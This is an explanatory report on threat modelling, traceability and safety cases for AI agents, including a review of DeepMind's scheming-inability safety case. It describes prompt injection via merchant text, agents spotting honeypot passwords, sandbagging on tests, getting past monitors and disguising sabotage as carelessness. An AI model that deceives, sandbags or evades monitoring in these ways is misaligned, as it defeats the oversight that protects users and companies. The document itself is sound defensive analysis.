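People who write text that the agent reads may need even less access. In another demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant claims in its product terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A badly configured consent check accepts this explanation, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid because the merchant influenced the transaction before anyone signed it.

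Aviv and colleagues respond with a rule that merchant content may report a price but can't justify raising a limit. The same principle suits the coding agent, since a customer's issue may describe a bug but shouldn't give its author any say over what the agent discloses. The company would also have to apply it to other writers, including maintainers of the public libraries the agent downloads.

### When the agent itself may be the attacker

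The payment protocol's specification treats every role run by a language model as a potential attacker. One reason to do this is that an outsider might manipulate the model. Another is that the agent's own aims might differ from its developers', as in the scheming branch of the robotics company's safety case.

If the attacker is an outsider, "the agent puts the password in a reply" depends on a vulnerability, and the company could respond partly by training the agent to ignore requests for it. If the agent is the attacker, the same condition is an anti-requirement, something the agent can do itself. The company then has to assign every subgoal about secrets to something other than the agent, such as a gateway or an approver. Aviv and colleagues similarly assume that no language model runs the component that shows the user a transaction and obtains consent.

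The questions about motive also become less useful. Analysts can often guess what a thief wants and set aside anti-goals that no thief would pursue. They can't do this for an agent whose aims they don't know, so the lack of an obvious motive is a poor reason to drop an anti-goal.

The agent's knowledge is uncertain as well. Van Lamsweerde's "Most Knowledgeable Attacker" rule assumes that the attacker knows the analysts' whole model of the system, which he says is trivially satisfied because the analysts play the attacker themselves. But a language model may know of a weakness in the company's software that the analysts have never heard of, so their knowledge is not an upper limit on the agent's. The agent may also find out about the defences. The fake database password works as an alarm only if the agent can't tell it is fake, and an agent that can read the monitoring code might well be able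 to tell.

Abilities are harder still. The agent's permissions limit which commands it can run, and analysts can assume that it might run any of them. But they can't tell from the permissions whether it could persuade the approver, or write a vulnerability that an experienced reviewer would miss. Analysts can look at past crimes to judge what human attackers can do, but evaluators have to measure the agent's skill, and an agent that wants to appear harmless could deliberately do badly on the test.

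The cautious course is to assume that the agent has a skill until there is good evidence that it doesn't. The drawback is that the company can't count on approval to block any branch if the agent might be able to fool the approver. The assumption may be far too pessimistic for a weak model, but relaxing it requires evidence about the model as well as the company's network.

### Other ways to fill in the tree

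An *attack tree* also puts an attacker's aim at the root and branches into ways of achieving it. Van Lamsweerde's trees differ mainly in how analysts build them. Analysts get the root by negating a stated goal, so they know where to start, and they can derive branches formally as well as by brainstorming.

Microsoft's STRIDE starts instead from a diagram of how data moves between outside parties, processes and data stores. Analysts check each process for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They check the other elements of the diagram for only some of these. They then use a catalogue of small threat trees to identify specific threats of each kind.

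The diagram makes STRIDE more thorough than brainstorming. If the backup service is on the diagram, somebody has to ask whether data could leak on the way to it. But the categories fit AI agents awkwardly. A customer who files a misleading issue under their own name hasn't impersonated anybody or altered anyone else's data. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) widens the categories. For example, it counts jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) as elevation of privilege.

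Published threat lists are another source of branches. In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications and version 1.1 of its more detailed taxonomy of threats and mitigations. More than 100 experts contributed to the Top 10, which OWASP presents as a "clear starting point". The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and rogue agents. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems, which covers both safety and security failures.

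The entry on poisoned memory would add a branch to the tree for the coding agent. An outsider's request could stay in the agent's notes and take effect during a later task, after staff had closed the original issue. But a top-ten list leaves out lesser risks on purpose, so a tree that covers every entry can still be incomplete.

Analysts using any of these methods can misunderstand what the agent's tools do. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat et al., 2026) describes an agent with two tools that look harmless. One fetches news and leaves its access token in shared memory. The other saves the user's preferences by sending everything in shared memory to a server that doesn't need the token. An analyst who read only the tools' descriptions would have no reason to add this leak to the tree. The paper cites research that found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases.

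Their software works out each tool's capabilities from its code. A language model helps interpret the results, but its output can't override facts established by the code analysis. When the researchers planted such chains in agents, the software scored 0.980 out of 1 at reconstructing them, compared with 0.903 for the best method that used only a language model. In 43 unmodified agents, it found 123 paths to running code or exposing credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists. The software doesn't cover tools whose code is unavailable or designed to evade analysis.

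### How many threats analysts miss

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many of the threats in STRIDE's catalogue people find. Over two years, ten teams of master's students (41 people) analysed a newspaper publishing system. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and checked the teams' reports. In a third year, four more teams analysed a version with login and access controls.

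| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable threats that teams found, on average | 36% | 31% |
| Reported threats that were correct, on average | 81% | 76% |

One team raised the first average by missing only 2 of 55 threats. Another missed 52 of 60, and the median team found about a quarter. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a team's confidence is poor evidence that its list is complete.

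The participants were students, but they had three lectures on threat modelling, and Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft have at most two hours of training in it. The scoring is a more serious limitation. The experts accepted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a real threat outside the catalogue would have counted as a mistake. The 36% is therefore the share of catalogued threats that the teams found, and the study can't show how many threats the catalogue lacked.

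STRIDE was still useful. Before using it, all four third-year teams neglected the requirements for checking users' identities, although their instructions asked for them. After using it, they added sensible ones, such as a time limit on login sessions.

The way a team works also affects which threats it finds. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared analysts who considered risk first with those who considered it last. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats, while the risk-last group found more medium- and low-priority ones and finished early. Comparing only the total number of threats each group found would not show this difference in priority.

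For AI agents, the measurements are newer and rougher. Aviv and colleagues compared their catalogue of 48 threats to the payment protocol with the output of STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. The tool found 32 of the 48, fully or in part. It missed one of nine threats involving false authority, but four of seven involving accountability, such as a lack of evidence for a dispute. Two independent annotators concluded that all 16 missed threats were valid and distinct from the others.

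Each of the tool's 124 entries matched at least one of the catalogue's 48 threats, so the tool also produced nothing that the catalogue lacked. This is limited evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the researchers gave the tool the same account of the protocol's stages and security properties that they had used, and both analyses could have missed the same threats. Another language model did the matching, and the researchers checked its positive matches but not its negative ones, so some of the 16 unmatched threats may have matches that it overlooked.

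In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's separate Top 10 for applications that use language models, nine categories of which applied to the system. Two methods identified threats in four of those nine categories, and the third, modelled on STRIDE, identified threats in three. The third method missed prompt injection, in which text that a model reads steers its behaviour, even though the system processes emails from outside. None of the methods identified excessive agency, in which a model has more power to act than it should.

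The study covers one system, and the researchers used their own judgment to match threats to categories. They also examined only the parts that use language models and the data flowing in and out, which may have made supply-chain problems harder to see. Even so, if the company with the coding agent had relied on any one of these methods alone, it might never have asked whether the agent needed access to the database password.

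### What a finished tree covers

Each complete branch of an anti-goal tree is an argument that an attack would work, given certain abilities and weaknesses. Blocking every branch protects the goal only if the tree includes every possible attack. In the banking example, van Lamsweerde looks for conditions that are *sufficient* for a thief to learn an account number and its PIN. Guessing either one from the other is sufficient, but so is finding both on a piece of paper in somebody's wallet. The analysts therefore need to ask about leftover cases, as they do with obstacles. Here, they would ask how an outsider could still learn the password if every branch were blocked.

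The tree also depends on which attackers the analysts assumed. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, note that practitioners usually leave the assumptions behind a threat model implicit. The company should write its own assumptions at the top of the tree, because the finished tree supports only the claim that a customer who can only write issues and read public replies has no listed way to obtain the password. If the same customer also maintains a library that the agent downloads, the claim no longer applies.

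## Tracing every hazard to a test and a result

By this point the company has twelve hazards, each with a safety goal, subgoals, assumptions and obstacles, and its testers have written thirty tests. If only the testers remember which test belongs to which hazard, nobody else can check whether the tests cover the list. Assumptions raise the same problem. If the company learns that a customer maintains a library the agent downloads, somebody has to find every claim that depends on customers only being able to write issues and read replies.

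Engineers deal with both problems through *traceability*, roughly the ability to follow a requirement forwards and backwards through its whole life. They record *trace links*, which connect two items, such as a hazard and the test meant to cover it. Safety guidelines in aviation, car-making and several other industries require these links, as Rempel (2016) notes in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*.

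### Recording and querying the links

The company first decides which kinds of item to link. Rempel's planning procedure starts from the purpose. Engineers identify what the project wants to achieve, then the activities that serve it, and only then the chains of links that those activities need. Here the company wants to know whether it has tested every hazard on the agent it currently runs, so it needs this chain:

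hazard → safety goal → subgoal → test → result → model version

Assumptions need links too. For example, the closure assumption about how data leaves should link to the split that relies on it and to its evidence.

Recording a link takes little effort if people do it as they work. A tester can put the subgoal's number in the test file, and the testing software can save the model version, tools and permissions with each result. But Rempel writes that projects rarely plan their links and often add them as an afterthought, with mistakes that often go unnoticed.

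The analysts can then trace the links forwards from each hazard to find chains that stop early, such as a subgoal without a test or a test that nobody has run. They can also trace backwards from each test to find tests that aren't linked to any hazard. NASA's software handbook recommends checking in both directions, so that engineers test everything they require and develop only what they require.

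Links also go out of date, so when the item at either end changes, the software should mark the link as *suspect* until somebody reviews it. Suppose the company rewords "no reply contains a secret" to forbid any part of a secret in any form. The links to the old tests become suspect, and because those tests search for whole passwords, a tester has to extend them or write new ones. A new model version makes every earlier result suspect. A busy team may be tempted to clear all those marks together, without the review they are meant to prompt.

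Rempel describes a related "Big Freeze" problem, in which assessment and certification cost so much that makers find it hard to change a certified product. Rempel's answer was a prototype that can reassess the links whenever an item changes. This suits AI agents, whose models change often, but it works only for changes the company knows about. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model without telling its users, and then no link becomes suspect. Rerunning some tests on a fixed schedule would give the company a chance to notice such an update.

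### The coding agent's matrix

The table below summarises the links for the coding agent, including the seven hazards the company added after H5. The company recently moved from version 3 of the model to version 4.

| Hazard | Linked tests | Latest results | Currently covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: a secret leaves the company through the agent | 6 | Version 4 | Yes |
| H2: the product contains a vulnerability that the agent introduced | 4 | Version 4 | Yes |
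| H3: the agent has destroyed or altered data that nobody can restore | 3 | Version 4 | Yes |
| H4: the records show a known vulnerability as fixed when it is not | 0 | None | No |
| H5: a program keeps running with the agent's permissions after the task | 1 | Version 3 | No |
| H6: the agent is acting on a request from somebody with no authority to make it | 3 | Version 4 | Yes |
| H7: the main code contains changes that the approver did not see | 1 | Version 4 | Yes |
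| H8: the agent has weakened the product's own security tests | 2 | Version 3 | No |
| H9: the product includes a malicious library that the agent downloaded | 2 | Version 4 | Yes |
| H10: staff cannot stop the agent during a task | 1 | Version 3 | No |
| H11: the agent's work has taken the product offline | 1 | Version 4 | Yes |
| H12: the agent has more access than its task needs | 0 | None | No |

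Ten of the twelve hazards (83%) have a linked test. But three of those ten (H5, H8 and H10) have results only from version 3, so just seven hazards (58%) have results for the agent the company now runs. A manager who saw only the 83% would probably assume it described the current agent.

Here, "covered" means that somebody has run a test on the current version, even if the agent failed it. The company therefore has to record passes and failures separately.

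Some of the old results may still be useful. Whether a leftover program keeps running (H5) may depend mostly on how the machine shuts down after a task. If the machine hasn't changed, an engineer could write down that argument and clear the mark. The same argument would be weak for H8, because whether the agent weakens a security test depends largely on the model.

The two hazards with no tests need different responses. For H4, testers could give the agent a vulnerability that is hard to fix and check whether the issue stays open. H12 concerns permissions, which a person can check by reading the configuration. The company should link H12 to that review and its date, or the row will show a gap indefinitely.

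The table can also hide gaps because it has only one row per hazard. Suppose two of the tests for H1 look for secrets in replies and the other four look in commits. The table would show H1 as covered, even though no test checks network requests or the shared folder. A second table with a row for each subgoal would show those gaps.

The table links 24 of the 30 tests to hazards. The other six trace to no hazard, and the company should find out why before deleting any. A test might check that the agent writes working code, which has nothing to do with safety, or it might cover a feature the company has since removed. It may also address a hazard but have lost its link. If one of the six checks that leftover programs stop, it belongs to H5, and a result from version 4 would raise current coverage from seven hazards to eight.

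The most useful explanation for a test with no linked hazard would be that the hazard is missing from the list. For instance, a tester may have checked whether the agent copies code that the company has no right to use. None of the twelve hazards covers this, so the company should consider adding one. This is one of the few ways the matrix itself can reveal a gap in the list. It works only if testers write some tests without looking at the list, because a test derived from a listed hazard will always have a hazard to link to.

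### How often the links are missing

Even manufacturers who had to show their links to a regulator often did it badly. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined the links in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to assess the products' safety in good time. According to Rempel's account, the manufacturers tried to follow the agency's guidance in every submission, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some lacked whole chains of links, and others had missing or redundant links. Some links connected items at the wrong level of detail, so a reader could not tell why they were there. A single link from H1 to a folder of forty test files would have this fault.

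In 2014 Rempel and others compared seven safety-critical systems with the guidelines that applied to them. They extracted the kinds of item and link that each guideline prescribes, then looked for these in the projects' records. None of the seven fully conformed. According to a seminar announcement from Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, a comparison of this kind covering cars, aircraft, medical devices and spacecraft found missing chains, missing and redundant links, and problems with the level of detail. According to Rempel, the review of medical submissions found almost the same problems. The two studies also share researchers, so they support each other less than they first appear to.

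Both samples are small, and neither study shows how often a missing link hid a real hazard. A missing link may mean that nobody tested the hazard, or only that somebody tested it and didn't record the connection, and in either case the reviewer can't tell whether the product is safe.

Reconstructing links afterwards can be hard enough to change a project's plans. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes how researchers from the Blekinge Institute of Technology tried to link a large telecommunications company's development records so that they could study software quality there. They ended up publishing the experience as an example of the difficulties that a lack of traceability can cause.

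Some evidence suggests that better links lead to better software. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises an experiment in which 71 people did programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. A follow-up study with Rempel measured how well the existing links supported a development activity in each component of several open-source projects, and compared this with the component's defects. The relationship was statistically significant, but Mäder's summary doesn't give its size.

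The experiment is the stronger evidence because it varied whether people had the links. In the open-source projects, careful developers may have both recorded more links and made fewer mistakes. Neither study measured whether links help people find untested hazards. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) repeats the finding about defects and adds that other uses of links need further study. One of these is working out what a change affects, which includes marking suspect links.

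### Benchmarks and the risks they leave untested

Researchers have made similar matrices for AI as a whole, using published lists of risks as the rows and *benchmarks* (standard sets of test tasks) as the columns. The lists don't link the risks to benchmarks. The MIT AI Risk Repository covered 74 frameworks by its fourth version, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that it does not aim to show how to measure a given risk.

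In the largest of these audits by number of questions, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 22 categories. The categories came from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and nine *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies. Their paper, *Bench-2-CoP*, reports that five of the categories had no questions at all:

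- evading human oversight;
- self-replication or self-improvement;
- automated AI research;
- colluding with other AI systems;
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems.

Most of the questions came from tests of general knowledge, such as MMLU, which consists largely of exam questions. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that large developers commonly cited, plus one newer set, and they acknowledge that specialised and confidential tests also exist. The five zeros therefore apply only to those six benchmarks.

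A language model did the sorting. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but some of its labels look wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The model labeled 1,852 of them as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination (presenting false information as fact).

A newer audit, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), compared 40 agent benchmarks with ten kinds of risk. Its catalogue includes dedicated tests for three of the five missing categories: evading oversight, self-replication and collusion. But none of the 40 benchmarks focused mainly on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when somebody rewords a task, and only seven mentioned it in passing.

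Li and colleagues also found that "coverage counts overstate evaluation depth". The memory row of their matrix looks well covered because seven benchmarks mainly concern an agent's memory, but none of them tests what happens when an agent's working text grows too long and its software replaces it with a summary. The summary may drop an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", and the researchers cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. The company with the coding agent could run all seven benchmarks and still miss this route to H3.

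One person assigned the coverage ratings. Language models then flagged cells to recheck, but no second person rated the benchmarks independently, so another reader might rate some cells differently. A broader review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), also found systematic imbalances in which risks the benchmarks cover. It sorted the risks by how aware people are of each one and how well they understand it.

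### Who draws the links under EU rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. According to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), the Act does not specify which tests provide meaningful evidence about which risks.

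The Code of Practice turns the Act's principles into more specific commitments. It names four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Prandi and colleagues found no formal mapping from these risks to the capabilities and propensities in the code. Developers therefore usually have to draw the links themselves in their own reports. Emmerson and colleagues write that developers typically decide internally which benchmarks to use and how to combine the scores.

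How tests are linked to hazards can matter more than the number of tests. Prandi and colleagues linked about 88% of the questions in their six benchmarks to harmful manipulation, including questions about hallucination and bias. They classified only 642 of the 194,955 questions (0.3%) as testing the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Prandi and colleagues' figure for loss of control is only 0.4%, and even that is too high. It is based on 844 questions, 813 of which are labelled "misalignment with human intent", but they found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still resist being shut down.

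Emmerson and colleagues make their links easier to challenge. They connect each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to one of the four risks, and their public dashboard shows which of 19 benchmarks contribute to each score. A reader who thinks a benchmark is irrelevant can at least see that it counted. The researchers don't treat these links as definitive, and they warn that some harms may be weakly represented or absent.

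### When a linked test does not suit its hazard

A full matrix shows that every listed hazard has a test, but not that the test suits the hazard. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can take control of it. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 100% of the time and those in InjecAgent never did. A company testing one of these three models for hidden instructions would have recorded a perfect result if its matrix linked the hazard to InjecAgent, and total failure if it linked the hazard to AgentDojo.

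Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to capable agents following every instruction, including planted ones. This doesn't explain why the same models resisted every attack in InjecAgent. The two benchmarks use different attacks and tools, and the samples were modest (250 cases and 50), so each result may be accurate for its own cases. The matrix doesn't show which attacks resemble the ones the company's agent will face, so the company would need to find that out separately.

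A test can also miss a hazard because it checks the wrong place. Li and colleagues describe AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, in which checking only the final output missed 41.7% of violations. The coding agent's tests for H1 would similarly miss a leak if they examined only its replies while it wrote passwords to the shared folder.

The link between a hazard and its test can also fail when testers adapt the test. Emmerson and colleagues reworded benchmark items and placed them in realistic scenarios, partly because models may have seen the published versions during training. A human rater compared a sample of the new items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, with agreement lowest for harmful manipulation. Without that comparison, the other 17% would still be linked to the original harm.

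Even a suitable test can give a misleading entry if the matrix records only its average score. When Emmerson and colleagues counted each item's worst response instead, their 18 models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

When software writes the links, high coverage is easier to achieve but less informative. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes a tool that drafts assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. Across 70 drafts, 307 of 356 pieces of evidence (86.2%) were linked to a company document. The researchers state that this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The 307 links led to only 42 different sources, so a mistake in one document could affect several arguments.

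A full matrix can't show that the list of hazards is complete, and neither can the unbroken links that Tetteh and colleagues' software required. Deleting H4 and H12 from the list would even raise current coverage from 58% to 70%.

People who read a coverage score may not notice these limits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and rate their own understanding of its scores. Twenty chose four or five out of five for understanding what the scores represent, but only ten did for understanding what they do not represent. The company could reduce this problem by printing the untested hazards, the outdated results and the date of the last hazard analysis next to the percentage.

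## Having outsiders challenge the split

People who write a list of hazards have trouble noticing what is missing from it. The company's analysts assumed that data leaves only through replies, commits and network requests because that is how they picture the system. The testers worked from the same picture, so neither group is thinking about the backup service. The argument seems right to both groups when they reread it, and every passed test makes them more confident in it.

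Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives it as one reason to bring in outsiders, along with conflicting incentives, since a developer usually wants to release the product it is assessing. The format of a safety case may add to the problem because its authors set out to argue for a conclusion. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a case only rubber-stamps a decision, and critics said this of the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

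A reviewer who starts by reading the developer's list tends to adopt it, and can quickly lose the advantage of being an outsider. *Lessons from External Review* therefore recommends that reviewers draw up their own *risk pathways*, the routes by which the system could cause serious harm, before comparing them with the developer's. Each reviewer should work alone before the group meets, so that the first confident speaker doesn't set everyone's agenda. If a reviewer of the coding agent lists "a backup service copies the agent's notes" and the company doesn't, either the company has a reason to exclude that route or its list has a gap.

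### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

Reviewers also go through the authors' argument step by step and write down *defeaters*, specific doubts that would undo a claim or a step if they were true. There are three main kinds, illustrated here with the claim that no secret leaves through the coding agent:

- a *rebutting* defeater makes a claim false, as when the network filter is in log-only mode and lets a password through;
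- an *undercutting* defeater breaks a step, as when every subgoal holds but the secret leaves in two halves;
- an *undermining* defeater discredits the evidence, as when the agent recognised the testers' fake password.

An obstacle to a subgoal can serve as a rebutting defeater. The other two kinds of defeater concern the argument and its evidence, so an obstacle analysis could miss them. A defeater also has to be specific enough for someone to answer. "Every fake password in the tests begins with TEST" is more useful than "the tests may be unrealistic" because someone can respond by changing the passwords.

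*Eliminative argumentation* builds a whole safety case around such doubts. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They argue that people should become more confident in a claim as they eliminate reasons to doubt it, not simply as they collect favourable results. If the agent might have recognised the fake password in fifty tasks without a leak, running fifty more with the same password wouldn't remove that doubt. Changing the password so that the agent can't recognise it as fake would strengthen the argument more.

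The method records progress as a pair of numbers. If the company lists four defeaters for its claim about network requests and eliminates three, the record is 3|4. If a reviewer then finds two more, it becomes 3|6. The filter hasn't changed, but the company now knows it had less reason for confidence than it thought.

A score of 3|4 means that the team has eliminated three of the four defeaters it identified, not that the claim has a 75% chance of being true. The score gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one, so a team could improve its record by splitting an easy doubt into five and eliminating each. Eliminating a defeater also takes evidence, which may have defeaters of its own. Most importantly for completeness, the score covers only the defeaters that somebody wrote down. A careless team that thinks of two and eliminates both gets 2|2, while a careful team that finds twenty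 and eliminates eighteen gets 18|20, which looks worse. The list of defeaters is more useful than the score because a reader can see which doubts the team considered and why it dismissed them.

Assurance 2.0, the framework behind the robotics company's safety case, combines an ordinary argument for safety with defeaters, which are doubts raised against that argument. Barrett and colleagues describe three views of such a case: the positive argument, the defeaters, and the risk that remains. A team must either answer each defeater or estimate the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable.

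### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using an AI model inside the company. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They based this on what the model was able to do, so they did not have to prove that it had no hidden aims, which is harder.

Let H mean that the model causes severe harm, S that it has the stealth of the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness. The argument has two premises:

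- H → (S ∧ A): severe harm requires both capabilities;
- ¬S ∨ ¬A: the model lacks at least one of them.

The conclusion, ¬H, follows. The first premise works like a closure assumption, because it says that every route to severe harm requires both capabilities. For stealth, DeepMind's researchers supported this premise by comparing AI models with employees. In their view, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. They supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

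DeepMind's researchers limited the case to harm through scheming in internal use and extended it only to "immediate successors" within four months. They also listed defeaters, or ways the case could fail. An AI might act too fast for people to follow, have more opportunities than an employee, or write code that no reviewer understands. Reviewers might check large volumes of AI-written code less carefully, and a developer might cut back on oversight. The tests might be too hard or too specialised to reveal what the model could do in practice, or the model might have deliberately done badly on them (*sandbagging*). The human scores used for comparison came from few people and varied widely. The researchers still expected the case to hold in the near future, but they didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

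Six outsiders with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning then reviewed the case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work.

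The reviewers' published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Five of DeepMind's ten concern the premise that severe harm requires both capabilities, and all five are about ways that overseeing an AI might be harder or weaker than overseeing staff. None covers the possibility that an AI could do severe harm with only one of the two capabilities. The reviewers added two defeaters that do. An AI with stealth but no situational awareness might find the facts it needs in its instructions, and one with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. This fits the usual pattern of confirmation bias, in which authors see weaknesses in the parts of an argument more easily than in how they divided it.

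### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers challenged the first premise by looking for cases in which people had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. They emphasised two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls and reached systems where it could do great damage.

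The safety case doesn't define "severe", and whether these incidents count depends first on that definition. The reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's loss does not. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", a standard that even the CrowdStrike outage may not meet.

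Both incidents were accidents. If the CrowdStrike outage was severe, they contradict DeepMind's claim, as worded, that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". They are weaker evidence about scheming, because an accident shows that a bad change can get through, not that somebody could get one through on purpose. A schemer would have to choose a change that did enough damage, and repeated failures might expose it.

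The accidents do suggest that a schemer could manage with less stealth than DeepMind assumed, because it could disguise sabotage as carelessness. Suppose a company's checks catch 99% of a certain kind of dangerous bug, and an agent deliberately writes one such bug a week. The chance that at least one gets through in a year is about 41%. Staff would find dozens of the bugs, but might conclude that the agent was unreliable rather than hostile. They might also stop using the agent, so the two incidents don't show how much stealth would be enough.

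According to the reviewers, DeepMind deliberately worded its top claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the AI was scheming. Accidents are fair counterexamples to the broad claim. They weaken the narrower claim about scheming in the text of DeepMind's paper, but don't refute it.

The review's appendix mentions a better counterexample to the narrower claim, but only in passing. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had concealed with fictitious trades. Kerviel deliberately deceived the bank under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. The bank had failed to follow up dozens of alerts, which suggests that he did not need to be unusually good at hiding his trades, even if DeepMind could reply that he was.

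### Routes that the argument leaves out

The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks *both* capabilities. This would help if severe harm requires at least one of them:

H → (S ∨ A)

The model would then have to lack stealth and situational awareness for the conclusion to follow.

But the repair doesn't cover every route the reviewers describe. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live products. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without realising that it makes an outage more likely. The new settings then cause failures across Google Cloud under normal variations in traffic. The agent doesn't need stealth or situational awareness to cause this outage. To deal with this route, DeepMind would have to restrict the top claim to scheming or add a separate argument about mistakes.

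The reviewers also modeled the system as eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the agent's memory, its tools and the monitoring. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model. Other components can supply part of what the model lacks, which lowers the skill it would need itself. For example, stored notes can reveal facts about the company over many sessions, and the software that directs the agent can combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence.

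Some gaps lie between safety cases. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, evaluates models for misuse, for their ability to speed up AI research, and for misalignment. Assessing each category separately could miss combinations, such as a malicious employee (misuse) working with a model that has aims of its own (misalignment). The framework also does not cover mistakes or the interaction of several AI systems, which another DeepMind paper lists as sources of risk. The claim that each category is acceptably safe would therefore need a side-claim that the categories cover every serious risk, including combinations.

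The reviewers also found that, inside the argument, no side-claims established that the subclaims covered everything or that they did not affect one another. DeepMind also attached test results directly to claims, without an argument connecting the two. For instance, it supported the claim that the stealth tests reflect the stealth real scheming would require by citing the tests themselves.

The reviewers criticised DeepMind for following no recognised method of hazard analysis, but they brainstormed their own pathways as a group and developed four. They had also read the three threat models in DeepMind's paper before they started, so their list is not independent of DeepMind's. It can show that DeepMind's list is incomplete, but nothing suggests that it is complete itself.

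The team nearly left out several significant points that the structured review had not developed. It found them at the end, when it returned to the doubts each member had written down on first reading the case. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability might be partial. Another was that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. A company that commissions a review should ask for the reviewers' first notes along with the final report.

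### How much the tests support

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They used five grades, from strong support to evidence against the claim. They did not calculate a ratio because the estimates would be subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
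| Gemini does worse than people on those tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini fails those tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence is fairly good on how Gemini performed but weaker for the conclusion the company wants to draw. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported that conclusion. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get past a monitoring system. Another test, which measured whether models could sway people's decisions without being noticed, gave some evidence against the conclusion, because models succeeded 35% to 56% of the time.

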